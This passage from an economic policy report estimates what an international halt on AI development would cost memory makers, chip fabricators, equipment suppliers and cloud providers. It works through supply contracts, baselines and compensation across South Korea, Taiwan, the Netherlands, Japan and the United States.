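Chip orders did not fall with share prices. Memory companies told Park that customers were still asking for more chips, and Bank of America called the dispute short-term noise. In *앤스로픽이 던진 'AI 브레이크'…삼성·SK HBM 수요 흔드나* (2026), Kwon described political obstacles to a slowdown that appeared within days. President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that he would not allow a slowdown, and the head of the US Federal Trade Commission was sceptical of relaxing competition law so that AI companies could coordinate one. Kwon found no sign by 17 September that the large technology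 companies had cut their investment plans.

The record profits that Samsung and SK Hynix announced in October are weak evidence of the call's effect, because the quarter ended only 16 days after share prices fell. Their forecasts are more relevant. Samsung expected AI investment to reach a historic level in 2027 and the memory shortage to get worse. This suggests that buyers did not expect the call to lead to binding limits, so their reaction is a poor guide to how they would behave if governments imposed limits by law.

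### How supply contracts move the loss

Memory makers used to sell mostly under short-term contracts. *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities*, a note in Micron's 2025 accounts, describes substantially all of the company's customer contracts as short-term. The shortage has since led customers afraid of running out to commit to years of purchases under long-term supply agreements.

Samsung said in July that it planned to sell 60% to 70% of its memory capacity this way. It had already signed agreements with five of the largest data-centre operators, which the industry takes to be Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, and was negotiating with five more large AI customers. SK Hynix had about ten contract customers in mid-September, according to Korean reports. By late October it had 14, and their agreements covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The usual term is five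 years (Yang 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*), and SK Hynix was already discussing extensions with some customers.

Micron, which has disclosed more about its terms, has 16 agreements, 14 of which guarantee about $100 billion of revenue in total. According to Earnings Whispers' transcript of its June earnings call, seven are with large or medium-sized customers and typically run to the end of 2030, while the other nine are with smaller customers in the car industry and generally last three years. Fortune (2026) described the agreements as take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a customer to pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it takes delivery. Customers have backed the agreements with about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, according to S&P Global (2026).

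Under a training-only halt, contracts like these would shift part of the loss from Korean memory makers to American cloud companies. The cloud companies would still have to pay for memory they had ordered but no longer needed, so they would lose money before the Korean sellers did. South Korea's claim for those years should be reduced by whatever its companies collected under the contracts.

However, the agreements protect less revenue than the headline figures suggest. Micron's guaranteed minimum of $100 billion comes to about $20 billion a year, while its revenue in spring 2026 was running at $166 billion a year. The agreements cover roughly 20% of its output of DRAM (working memory, also used to build HBM) and a third of its output of NAND (storage memory), according to the Earnings Whispers transcript. Assuming Micron's 2025 product mix, those quantities would bring in about $190 billion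 over five years at spring 2026 prices, so the guaranteed minimum is only a little more than half of that. The largest contracts also cap the price of existing products at about the spring 2026 level.

The Korean agreements may protect sellers less than Micron's do. SK Hynix warned in its July prospectus that quantities and prices are "typically determined through mutual agreement at the time of purchase," and that important customers could reduce, delay or cancel orders. The company has signed more agreements since, but reserving half of its capacity would not necessarily guarantee half of its revenue. SK Hynix would also be reluctant to sue the few customers it depends on, the largest of which accounted for 24% of its revenue in 2025.

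### If a treaty made delivery illegal

A customer's duty to pay depends heavily on what the treaty forbids. Under a training-only halt, it would still be legal for SK Hynix to deliver memory and for its customers to use it to run existing models. A buyer might argue that the halt had destroyed its reason for buying, but courts rarely release a company from a contract merely because the contract has become unprofitable.

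A hardware shutdown would be different because the seller could no longer deliver. Under South Korea's Civil Act, a seller generally loses the right to payment if it cannot deliver and neither side is at fault. American sales law excuses a seller when a government order prevents delivery. The customer would owe nothing for chips it never received and could usually ask for its advance payments back. South Korea would then bear the loss that a take-or-pay contract had shifted to the United States.

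Companies can change these default rules with a force majeure clause, which lists the events that excuse each side and often includes acts of government. Its wording would determine, among other things, whether a treaty counts as such an act if the seller's own government chose to sign it, and whether the seller must return deposits it has already spent on a factory. The terms Micron has described, including minimum payments, deposits and price ceilings, do not settle these questions. Fortune reported that customers who walk away lose their money, but that does not establish what happens to customers whom the law forbids to buy.

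A hardware cap would cause a messier dispute. SK Hynix might be able to deliver only a third of what it had promised, with 14 customers each demanding a full share. Those customers would owe money for what they received, and who bore the cost of the rest would depend on their contracts.

Governments could settle much of this in the laws that put a treaty into effect. If American law required cloud companies to make their minimum payments even when nobody could deliver the chips, South Korea would receive compensation without a separate fund. The money would come from some of the largest companies in the United States, which would lobby hard for the opposite rule. South Korea would need to know which rule would apply before it agreed on a side payment.

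### What each kind of halt might cost

At its third-quarter rate, SK Hynix would bring in 418 trillion won of revenue a year. The rest of the calculation is based on assumptions. Micron's two data-centre units brought in 61% of its revenue in spring 2026, so 60% is a reasonable guess for the AI share of SK Hynix's revenue. That could be too low, because SK Hynix is the leading seller of HBM, or too high, because some data-centre memory isn't used for AI.

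The 25% figure for a training-only halt is the middle of the earlier estimate of how much new AI hardware goes to research and development. The hardware cap allows only the replacement of old chips, which would cut sales by about 70% if the 2025 ratio of purchases to installed chips still held. A cap at current output would not reduce current sales. The shutdown closes the AI memory production lines and does not let SK Hynix convert them to other products.

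The shares of memory that cannot be resold are guesses. With a severe shortage, other buyers might take half of the memory freed by a training-only halt. A cap would free nearly three times as much, so the calculation assumes that other buyers would take only 30% of it.

The table also includes a fall in the price of everything SK Hynix still sells, which the original formula left out. The fall is 20% under a training-only halt and 50% under a cap. A 50% fall would undo the doubling of the computer memory chip's price between March and September. Half of the remaining sales are treated as protected by long-term agreements, which is a generous assumption because little is certain about the prices in those agreements.

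| SK Hynix, trillion won a year | Training-only halt | Replacement-only hardware cap | Hardware shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 418 | 418 | 418 |
| Share from AI | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share tied to the halted activity | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| Share that cannot be resold | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Revenue lost through lower volume | 31 | 123 | 251 |
| Revenue lost through lower prices | 0.5 × 20% × 387 = 39 | 0.5 × 50% × 295 = 74 | 0 |
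| Total revenue lost | 70 | 197 | 251 |
| Income South Korea loses, at 60% | 42 | 118 | 150 |

The last row uses a higher percentage than the earlier example of a memory maker because SK Hynix now keeps far more of its revenue as profit. When prices fall, profit falls by the full amount of the lost revenue. For every 100 won of lost profit, the government would lose about 22 won in tax at the rate SK Hynix paid in early 2026. If foreigners own half of the shares, Korean shareholders would lose another 39 won, for a national loss of 61. Lower volume would save the company some costs, but its workers and Korean suppliers would also lose income, so 60 is a fair rough figure whether revenue falls because of price or volume.

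A training-only halt would then cost South Korea about $32 billion a year through SK Hynix alone, or 1.6% of its 2024 output. The cap would cost 4.6% and the shutdown 5.9%. If the shutdown closed entire factories, SK Hynix would also lose its sales of memory for phones and computers, and the country's loss would rise to about 250 trillion won, almost 10% of 2024 output.

Samsung sold even more memory in the third quarter, worth 140.7 trillion won (Park, 2026, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*). If a halt affected it in the same proportions, the combined loss would be about 2.3 times as large, or roughly 100 trillion won a year for a training-only halt and 350 trillion for a shutdown. Samsung's phone, television and appliance division lost 0.8 trillion won in the quarter, partly because memory was expensive. A halt would help that division by making memory cheaper, but no plausible gain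 there would come close to offsetting the chip division's losses.

More than half of the loss under a training-only halt comes from lower prices. Take-or-pay payments on half of the unsold memory would reduce the loss from unsold volume from 31 trillion won to about 16 trillion while the contracts lasted, but they would not compensate SK Hynix for lower prices on memory it sold at the market price. The size of the claim therefore depends on whether today's prices would have lasted without a halt.

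### Choosing a baseline year

Measured against 2025 revenue of 97 trillion won, a hardware shutdown would cost SK Hynix 58 trillion won in sales a year rather than 251 trillion. Measured against 2023 revenue, it would cost 20 trillion, even if AI's share of revenue had been as high then as it is now. SK Hynix made a loss of 9.1 trillion won in 2023, so a payer who insisted on using that year could argue that there was no profit to replace.

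Moving the baseline by a few months, even within the same year, could double the claim because profits have changed so quickly. Samsung's operating profit was 12.2 trillion won in the third quarter of 2025 (Samsung, 2025), then rose to 20.1 trillion, 57.2 trillion, 89.5 trillion and 107.4 trillion over the next four quarters.

Payers have good reason to suspect that some of these profits would disappear even without a halt. On 28 July 2026, with no halt in prospect, SK Hynix fell as much as 10.9% and Samsung 9.5%, more than either fell on 14 September. The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026) attributed the slump to worries that Nvidia might have to back an OpenAI data-centre project with about $250 billion, that China was making progress with its own chipmaking machines, and that cheap Chinese AI models might need less advanced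 hardware. CXMT had also just made a strong stock-market debut. A compensation fund that promised to make up any fall in share prices from the previous day would have owed South Korean investors a large sum for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

New factories could end the boom even if AI demand keeps growing. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix's record US IPO tests the AI trade's hottest corner* expected SK Hynix's first factory at Yongin to raise the company's capacity by about 60% by 2030. The analyst thought that this, together with expansions at Samsung, Micron and Chinese companies, would probably weaken the memory makers' power over prices and could bring on a downturn. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, but memory makers benefit from sounding confident when they are selling shares and negotiating long contracts.

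Suppose these new factories would have cut SK Hynix's revenue from 418 trillion won to 209 trillion by 2029 without a halt, and a halt cut it to 150 trillion instead. A claim measured from the 2026 peak would come to 268 trillion won of lost revenue, although the halt caused only 59 trillion of it. The payers would be compensating South Korea for another 209 trillion won lost to an ordinary memory slump.

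South Korea could fairly reply that an old baseline ignores growth its companies have already paid for. SK Hynix spent 27.5 trillion won on factories and equipment in 2025, more than three times its 2023 spending, and planned to spend much more in 2026. The first part of the Yongin factory is due to open in early 2027. If a halt left that factory empty, South Korea would suffer a real loss from the memory it could no longer make there, but a baseline of 2025 sales would count none of it.

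The two arguments conflict less if the baseline treats quantity and price separately. Payers could credit South Korea with the memory that its companies had built factories to make or had contracted to sell, but value it closer to the average price over a boom and slump. Long-term agreements give some evidence of that price, because buyers and sellers accepted the minimum terms before anyone knew whether a halt would happen. Micron's minimum is roughly half of what its customers would pay at spring 2026 prices. Valuing SK Hynix's current output at half its present price would give a baseline of about 209 trillion won a year, twice its 2025 revenue. A shutdown would then cost it about 125 trillion won of sales, before any credit for Yongin.

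Contracts would be reliable evidence only if the companies had signed them before treaty negotiations began. A chipmaker that knew its contracts would determine its compensation could offer customers a discount now in return for promises of large purchases later. Both sides might agree to this if they expected a halt to cancel the deliveries.

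## Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan: chip fabrication and chipmaking equipment

TSMC depends on the same AI boom as the Korean memory makers, but it has raised its prices far less. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin (TSMC's was 67.7%) and said customers could not survive if he charged them four or five times as much. A halt would therefore hurt TSMC mainly by reducing the number of chips it sells. Chipmaking equipment companies would be hurt earlier, as soon as chipmakers stopped building new factories.

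### How much of TSMC's revenue comes from AI

TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 68% of it from high-performance computing, according to Zhang's *台积电法说会*. This category includes AI processors and chips for personal computers, ordinary servers and network equipment. Its share of revenue was 58% in 2025 and 51% in 2024, Manufacturing Dive reported. AI accelerators, a narrower category that covers only processors designed for AI, made up a high-teens percentage of 2025 revenue, according to Futurum Group's *TSMC Q4 FY 2025 Results and FY 2026 Outlook Signal AI-Led Growth*.

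Together, the two figures allow a rough estimate of AI's current share of revenue, which neither gives directly. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of NT$3,809 billion for 2025, or about $122 billion. If accelerators made up 18% of that, they brought in $22 billion. In its January earnings call (posted on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum), TSMC forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. At that rate, accelerators would make up only about a fifth of 2026 revenue.

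That estimate is probably too low, because Wei said in July that AI growth was stronger than the forecast, and the accelerator figure may leave out many of the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI data centres. If AI instead accounts for all the growth in high-performance computing since 2025, its share is about 42%. The calculations below use 40%.

TSMC's 2025 revenue equalled about 15% of Taiwan's 2024 GDP. Profit is a safer comparison, and TSMC's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, about NT$876 billion, equalled almost 14% of GDP in an average quarter of 2024. That share omits TSMC's wages, which also count towards GDP, but it includes some profit from factories abroad, and the boom has raised Taiwan's GDP since 2024.

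Much of this profit leaves Taiwan, because foreign investors own roughly 70% of TSMC. If the company lost NT$100 of profit, the government would lose about NT$16 in tax at the rate TSMC paid in the third quarter, Taiwanese shareholders would lose about NT$25, and foreign shareholders would lose the other NT$59. Taiwan's GDP could therefore fall by about twice as much as its residents' income, and a government that based its claim on lost GDP would be asking other countries to compensate foreign shareholders too.

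### What else TSMC's factories could make

The newest phone and AI processors come from the same kinds of production lines, which the industry labels by generation in nanometres. TSMC is already converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and it shifts work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. After a halt, it could use most of its AI lines for phone and computer chips if there were enough demand.

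There might not be enough buyers to refill all the AI lines. Phone chips brought in $9.8 billion, or 21% of third-quarter revenue, compared with an estimated $18.7 billion from AI, so phone makers would have to buy almost three times as many chips as they do now. Wei described consumer demand as weak, partly because component prices had risen. Memory is one of those components, so a halt that made memory cheaper would help phone sales. Taiwan could then gain orders for phone processors worth a small part of what South Korea lost.

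A training-only halt might not leave many lines empty. An analyst on the July call said he and his colleagues assumed demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips was 30% to 50% above supply. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big". Suppose supply is 100, demand is 130 and all these chips are for AI. If the halt removes a quarter of demand, 97.5 remains and the lines are still almost full. If demand starts at 150, 112.5 remains and there is still a shortage.

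Those figures may overstate demand because they depend partly on customers' own forecasts. Wei said he believed each forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC sends its own staff to check whether American data centres are being built and will have electricity. A halt would also free up chips that AI developers already own, which would compete with TSMC's new chips for a few months.

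Advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its HBM, would be much harder to use for anything else. TSMC's main version is called CoWoS. Phone processors are small and do not sit beside HBM, so they can use simpler packages. TSMC now makes packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. Some processors for servers and network equipment need similar packaging, but many of those also go into AI data centres.

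In July, TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth, and Wei welcomed competitors who could provide more. TSMC's packaging lines would stay busy under a training-only halt, because inference chips need the same packaging, but many would stand idle under a severe hardware cap. TSMC planned to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask-making and some smaller items. Test equipment is easier to reuse than packaging equipment, because TSMC could refit many testers for other chips.

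Even some of TSMC's older lines depend on AI demand. Wei said power-management chips were in short supply because AI data centres need so many of them, while demand for most other chips from older lines was not strong.

TSMC is also building for sales it does not have yet. It expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, about 35% of its revenue. It has about 20 plants under way, compared with its usual four or five, according to Zhang in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. It plans 13 plants in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad. Analysts' average forecast for its capital spending in 2027 is $75 billion, though Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

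If a halt stopped this expansion, TSMC would lose what it had already spent on unfinished plants but save tens of billions of dollars a year in further spending. Much of that saving would be lost revenue for ASML, Tokyo Electron and other equipment makers.

### Why equipment makers lose more

A hypothetical chip industry has 100 production lines. Each year it replaces 10 worn-out lines and adds 20, so it buys equipment for 30. If it stops expanding, it buys equipment for only 10. Equipment orders fall by two thirds, while the 100 lines make as many chips as before.

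The size of the fall depends on how much of the buying was for expansion:

*fall in equipment orders = expansion rate ÷ (expansion rate + replacement rate)*

Orders would fall by 80% if the industry replaced 5% of its lines each year, and by half if it replaced 20%. Economists call this the accelerator effect, in which investment depends on how fast demand is growing rather than on how large it is.

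Equipment orders can fall sharply even while chip output grows. Suppose AI makes up 40% of chip demand and a training-only halt removes a quarter of that, or 10% of all demand. Suppose also that the industry has 100 production lines, 10 of which need replacing, and would have needed 120 next year without the halt. With the halt it needs 108, so it buys equipment for 18 lines (8 new and 10 replacements) instead of 30. Orders are 40% lower than they would have been without the halt, although chip output still grows by 8% from this year to next.

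Most of the damage to equipment sales is temporary. If demand then grows by 20% a year again, the industry buys equipment for about 32 lines in the second year, compared with 36 without a halt. Equipment makers would therefore need most of their compensation at the start, and payments based on the first year's loss would soon be far too high.

The effect is worse if demand for chips shrinks. Suppose an industry has 100 production lines and 10 wear out each year. If chip sales fall by 10%, it needs only 90 lines, so it can leave the worn-out ones unreplaced and order no equipment that year.

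Servicing income reduces equipment makers' losses, because machines that are still running need maintenance and spare parts. Suppose an equipment maker earns 75 from new machines and 25 from servicing. If chipmakers stop expanding and its income from new machines falls to 25, servicing still brings in 25, so its total income falls by half rather than by the two thirds it would lose if it sold only new machines.

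ASML had roughly this mix in 2025, but it counts upgrades to installed machines together with servicing. trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) reported that upgrades had been unexpectedly strong. Upgrades that let a machine process more wafers also expand a chipmaker's capacity. If upgrades made up 10 of the 25 and also fell by two thirds, the equipment maker's total would drop to about 43.

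The example leaves out machines that chipmakers buy to make better chips rather than more of them. A phone-chip maker moving to a new generation would need some new equipment even if its output stayed the same.

### ASML's order queue

ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were €11.66 billion, more than 50% higher than a year earlier, and its net profit rose from €2.1 billion to €4.96 billion. The company expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the whole year, about 36% more than in 2025, according to Jinrongjie's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026).

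In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect 2026 sales to be lower than 2025 sales. A compensation scheme that used this guidance as its baseline could have assumed no growth, and would then have underestimated ASML's 2026 sales by about €12 billion.

ASML had €5.4 billion of new orders in the third quarter of 2025, including €3.6 billion for extreme ultraviolet machines. It ended that year with a backlog of about €39 billion and then stopped publishing quarterly order figures. Demand has grown since, and some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030. AI demand has outpaced ASML's plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026).

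This queue would protect ASML from a mild halt. If one chipmaker cancelled an order, another could take the machine, and ASML might sell nearly as many machines as before, with shorter waits for customers. The queue would protect ASML much less under a hardware cap, because waiting customers would cancel too.

ASML reports its machine sales separately for logic and memory but does not break out AI, so outsiders cannot look up its AI share. Its customers' expansion plans are more informative. When an analyst asked why TSMC's capital spending was higher, Wei answered, "It's all AI related, everything." He later added that TSMC was also paying inflated prices for equipment, so some of the equipment makers' recent growth comes from higher prices.

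### Japan's suppliers

Tokyo Electron expects its operating profit to rise by 87% to ¥1.17 trillion ($7.4 billion) in the year to March 2027, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). If its operating margin is 30%, its sales would be about ¥3.9 trillion. Chiang's *Tokyo Electron raises outlook as AI data center spending lifts memory demand* (2026) describes customers buying machines for both memory and advanced processors, so a halt could reduce orders from South Korea and Taiwan at the same time.

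Advantest has 65% of the world market for machines that test finished chips (Yokoyama, *半導体検査装置の巨人･アドバンテスト､AIデータセンター向け半導体の需要増を追い風にどこまで伸びるのか*, 2026). In October it raised its forecast for the second time, to sales of ¥1.863 trillion and an operating profit of ¥967 billion, about 52% of sales (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *アドバンテスト、通期予想を再び上方修正 売上高1兆8630億円に 中間期は過去最高*, 2026). Advantest may be especially exposed to AI because complicated chips need more testing. Wei said that some customers' products needed so many more testers that there was a shortage.

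Smaller equipment makers are growing too. Quarterly revenue at Kokusai Electric, which makes machines that deposit thin films on wafers, rose 35.5% to ¥88.6 billion, EconoTimes reported in *KOKUSAI ELECTRIC Revenue Rises 35.5% on Chip Equipment Sales*.

Sales at the Japanese wafer makers Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO depend on how many chips the world makes, so a cap at current output would stop their sales from growing but wouldn't reduce them. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of storage memory, is exposed to falling prices, as the Korean companies are. The headline of *Kioxia Holdings' April-Dec. Net Profit Projected to Surge 24-Fold* (2026) suggests that most of its profit is new.

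### What each kind of halt might cost TSMC and ASML

The calculation for TSMC follows the one for SK Hynix. At the third-quarter rate, TSMC's annual revenue is $187 billion, and 40% of it comes from AI. A training-only halt affects a quarter of AI sales, but the shortage is so severe that TSMC resells four-fifths of that capacity and prices don't fall.

A replacement-only cap affects 70% of AI sales. TSMC resells a quarter of the affected capacity. If phone makers took all of it, they would have to buy about a third more. Prices fall by 10% on everything TSMC still sells. Under a cap at current output, TSMC loses no existing sales. In a shutdown, TSMC closes its AI lines and cannot convert them.

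For ASML, the formula needs a change. Its sales depend on chipmakers' growth, so the fall in equipment orders has to replace both the AI share and the share tied to the halted activity:

*lost revenue = revenue from new machines × fall in orders × share that cannot be resold + lost servicing income*

ASML's revenue is €46.6 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Servicing accounts for a quarter of this, €11.7 billion, and new machines for the other €35 billion. The calculation uses the industry of 100 lines, in which AI accounts for 40% of output and all of the growth.

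A training-only halt reduces orders by 40% in the first year, and waiting customers take half of the cancelled machines. A cap at current output reduces orders by two thirds. Under a replacement-only cap, the industry needs only 79 of its 100 lines, so it orders no new machines for about two years and pays for less servicing. A shutdown closes the 40 AI lines, and the other 60 need six replacements a year.

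| First-year loss | Training-only halt | Cap at current output | Replacement-only cap | Hardware shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC: lower volume, $ billion | 187 × 40% × 25% × 20% = 4 | 0 | 187 × 40% × 70% × 75% = 39 | 187 × 40% = 75 |
| TSMC: lower prices, $ billion | 0 | 0 | 10% × 148 = 15 | 0 |
| TSMC: share of revenue lost | 2% | 0% | 29% | 40% |
| ASML: new machines, € billion | 35 × 40% × 50% = 7 | 35 × 67% = 23 | 35 × 100% = 35 | 35 × 80% = 28 |
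| ASML: servicing, € billion | 0 | 0 | 21% × 11.7 = 2 | 40% × 11.7 = 5 |
| ASML: share of revenue lost | 15% | 50% | 80% | 70% |

ASML loses a larger share of its revenue than TSMC in every column. Under a cap at current output, ASML loses half its revenue and TSMC loses none. Dutch negotiators would therefore care a great deal about such a cap, while Taiwan might accept it without much argument.

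For ASML, the replacement-only cap is also slightly worse than the shutdown at first, because chipmakers can move idle machines from AI chip production to other lines instead of buying new ones. In a shutdown those machines are gone, so the remaining factories have to buy replacements from ASML.

The shutdown figures are based on the assumption that governments could close only the AI lines, which might be impossible when AI and phone chips share a factory. TSMC's advanced lines, 7-nanometre and newer, earn 79% of its wafer revenue. Closing all of them would cost TSMC about $148 billion a year, roughly twice the figure in the table. If governments also banned extreme ultraviolet lithography, ASML could lose most of its remaining business.

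### Comparing the four countries

This report counts 40% of TSMC's lost revenue as lost national income for Taiwan. Each $100 of unsold chips might reduce TSMC's profit by about $75, because the company has already paid for its factories. Taiwan would bear about $31 of that lost profit, and adding $9 for lost wages and lost orders to local suppliers brings its total loss to $40.

The Netherlands keeps less of ASML's revenue, perhaps 30%. If ASML sold €100 less, it would save about €43 in production costs and lose €57 of profit. About €10 of that profit would have gone to the Dutch government in tax and €5 to Dutch shareholders, if they own a tenth of the company. Dutch workers and suppliers would lose perhaps another €15. Some of the remaining loss would fall on Germany, where Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, so Germany could reasonably claim compensation too.

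For Japan, the calculation assumes that Tokyo Electron and Advantest lose the same share of revenue as ASML and that Japan keeps half of what they earn. South Korea's figures are the earlier estimates for SK Hynix and Samsung together.

On these assumptions, a training-only halt would cost the four countries about $80 billion in its first year, with South Korea bearing more than 90% of the loss. A shutdown would cost about $310 billion, with South Korea still bearing more than 80%. The total compensation therefore depends more on memory prices than on what happens to TSMC or ASML. The Dutch and Japanese losses might be cheap to compensate, but both countries could ask for more than they lost because they make machines the chip industry cannot do without, which gives them bargaining power.

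| Income lost in the first year, % of 2024 GDP | Training-only halt | Cap at current output | Replacement-only cap | Hardware shutdown | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 4 | 0 | 11 | 14 | Very high: depends on memory prices |
| Taiwan | 0.2 | 0 | 2.7 | 3.7 | High: AI's share of TSMC's revenue is a guess |
| Netherlands | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Moderate: depends on replacement rates and the order queue |
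| Japan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | High: covers only two companies |

The zero entries are the least uncertain in terms of sales volume, but not in terms of price. If a cap stopped AI demand from growing, output from new memory factories could push prices down even without a drop in sales volume. South Korea's other entries would roughly halve if governments valued its memory at half of today's price.

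Taiwan's loss from a shutdown would be 1.9% if AI made up 20% of TSMC's revenue, and 6.4% if it made up 68%. Closing every advanced line would raise the loss to about 7.4%. All these figures leave out Foxconn, Quanta and Taiwan's other server manufacturers, which have very large sales but thin profit margins. Under a training-only halt, Taiwan's loss could be several times the 0.2% estimate if the shortage of advanced chips is smaller than customers claim.

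The cost to the Netherlands of a cap at current output changes little with the replacement rate. It is 0.7% of GDP if chipmakers replace 5% of their lines a year and 0.5% if they replace 20%. On these assumptions, losing all of ASML's revenue would cost the Netherlands only about 1.2% of GDP, but most of the loss would fall on the region around Eindhoven. Losing every sale at Tokyo Electron and Advantest would cost Japan about 0.5% of GDP. Losses at Kioxia and the smaller equipment makers would add to this, and Kioxia's could raise Japan's total considerably if memory prices collapsed.

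## Cloud providers and the lenders behind their data centres

Most of the world's AI processors end up in data centres run by American cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google expected to spend about $590 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, or roughly 2% of United States GDP. A halt would therefore cause large financial losses in the United States, the country that allies would most likely ask for compensation.

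### What the cloud companies have sold in advance

Cloud companies sign contracts years before they deliver the computing, and they report the promised revenue they have not yet earned as backlog. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026), written for the investment newsletter Second Order by TKN, compares the three largest cloud companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed computing contracts by buyer and supplier. The table combines the two and takes Microsoft's cloud revenue from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

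| $ billion | Cloud revenue in the quarter | Capital spending in the quarter | Backlog | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 63.9 | 45.2 | 677 | about 300 (44%) |
| Amazon | 46.0 | 77.3 | 578 | 248 (43%) |
| Google | 30.7 | 51.4 | 561 | at least 121 (22%) |
| Oracle | 8.0 | 12 | 523 | about 300 (57%) |
| CoreWeave | 1.4 | 1.9 | 56 | at least 22 (40%) |

The first three rows are for July to September 2026. Oracle's figures are for the quarter ending in November 2025 and CoreWeave's are for the quarter ending in September 2025. Both companies have probably grown a lot since. The last column is approximate because it counts contracts at face value, including optional amounts and money the customer has already paid.

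Microsoft's figures suggest that the last column is about right. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said its backlog had grown by 84% in a year, but by only 25% without OpenAI. The backlog started that year at $368 billion, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. It reached $678 billion, whereas 25% growth would have taken it to $460 billion, so OpenAI accounts for at least $218 billion of the backlog.

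Current sales depend much less on the AI developers. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers that don't build frontier models. But OpenAI's share is rising quickly. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in that year and $10 billion in the following quarter. That quarter's $10 billion was 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox (Bishop, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, 2026). A halt would hurt Microsoft's expected growth more than its existing business.

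Oracle and CoreWeave have less other business to fall back on. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion rather than the $70 billion investors had been using. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's 6% during the day (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, 2026). The gap came from a difference in accounting, and OpenAI had not lost any customers.

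### How a halt would reach them

A training-only halt would not cancel most of these contracts. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion over the next seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the computing (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

Other contracts would lapse sooner. Conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). SpaceX has disclosed that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Anthropic expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of computing from Google between 2028 and 2031, but does not count this as an obligation. AIStockWire found no public document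 showing whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its $730 billion in contracts.

Even a binding contract is worth only what the customer can pay. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year. If a halt stopped that revenue from growing, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030, and it already had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its commitments over the same period come to $451.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It would be about $31 billion short before paying salaries. It could close that gap by cancelling some of the conditional contracts or by selling customers the computing it had been using for research. The cloud companies probably wouldn't lose much from Anthropic in the first two years, but they could lose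 a great deal later.

Cloud companies would also have to decide whether to finish data centres that nobody needed for training. Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft has not yet delivered, so if Microsoft stopped building to save money, it would lose its claim to payment for that part.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud companies would offer the idle processors to other users, who would take many of them. Amazon says its cloud is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). But some of those advance buyers are AI developers, so demand would fall as supply grew.

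A hardware cap or shutdown could instead raise rents. If governments stopped the supply of new chips but let companies keep running existing models, demand would eventually outgrow the installed chips, and their owners could charge more. Cloud companies might then profit from a policy that ruined their suppliers. They would lose heavily only if the halt also restricted inference or destroyed installed chips.

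### When a data centre cannot pay its lenders

A data centre built with borrowed money can fail long before its processors become useless. In an example with invented numbers, each processor costs $40,000, including its share of the building. The owner puts in $8,000 and borrows the other $32,000 at 9% interest, repaying it in equal instalments of $8,227 a year for five years. Electricity, staff and repairs cost another $3,000 a year. Customers rent the processor for 90% of the year, or 7,884 hours.

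*break-even rent = (loan payments + running costs) ÷ hours rented = (8,227 + 3,000) ÷ 7,884 = $1.42 an hour*

Before the halt, the processor rents for $2.20 an hour and leaves the owner about $6,100 a year after loan payments. If the rent falls below $1.42 an hour, the owner cannot pay the lenders in full.

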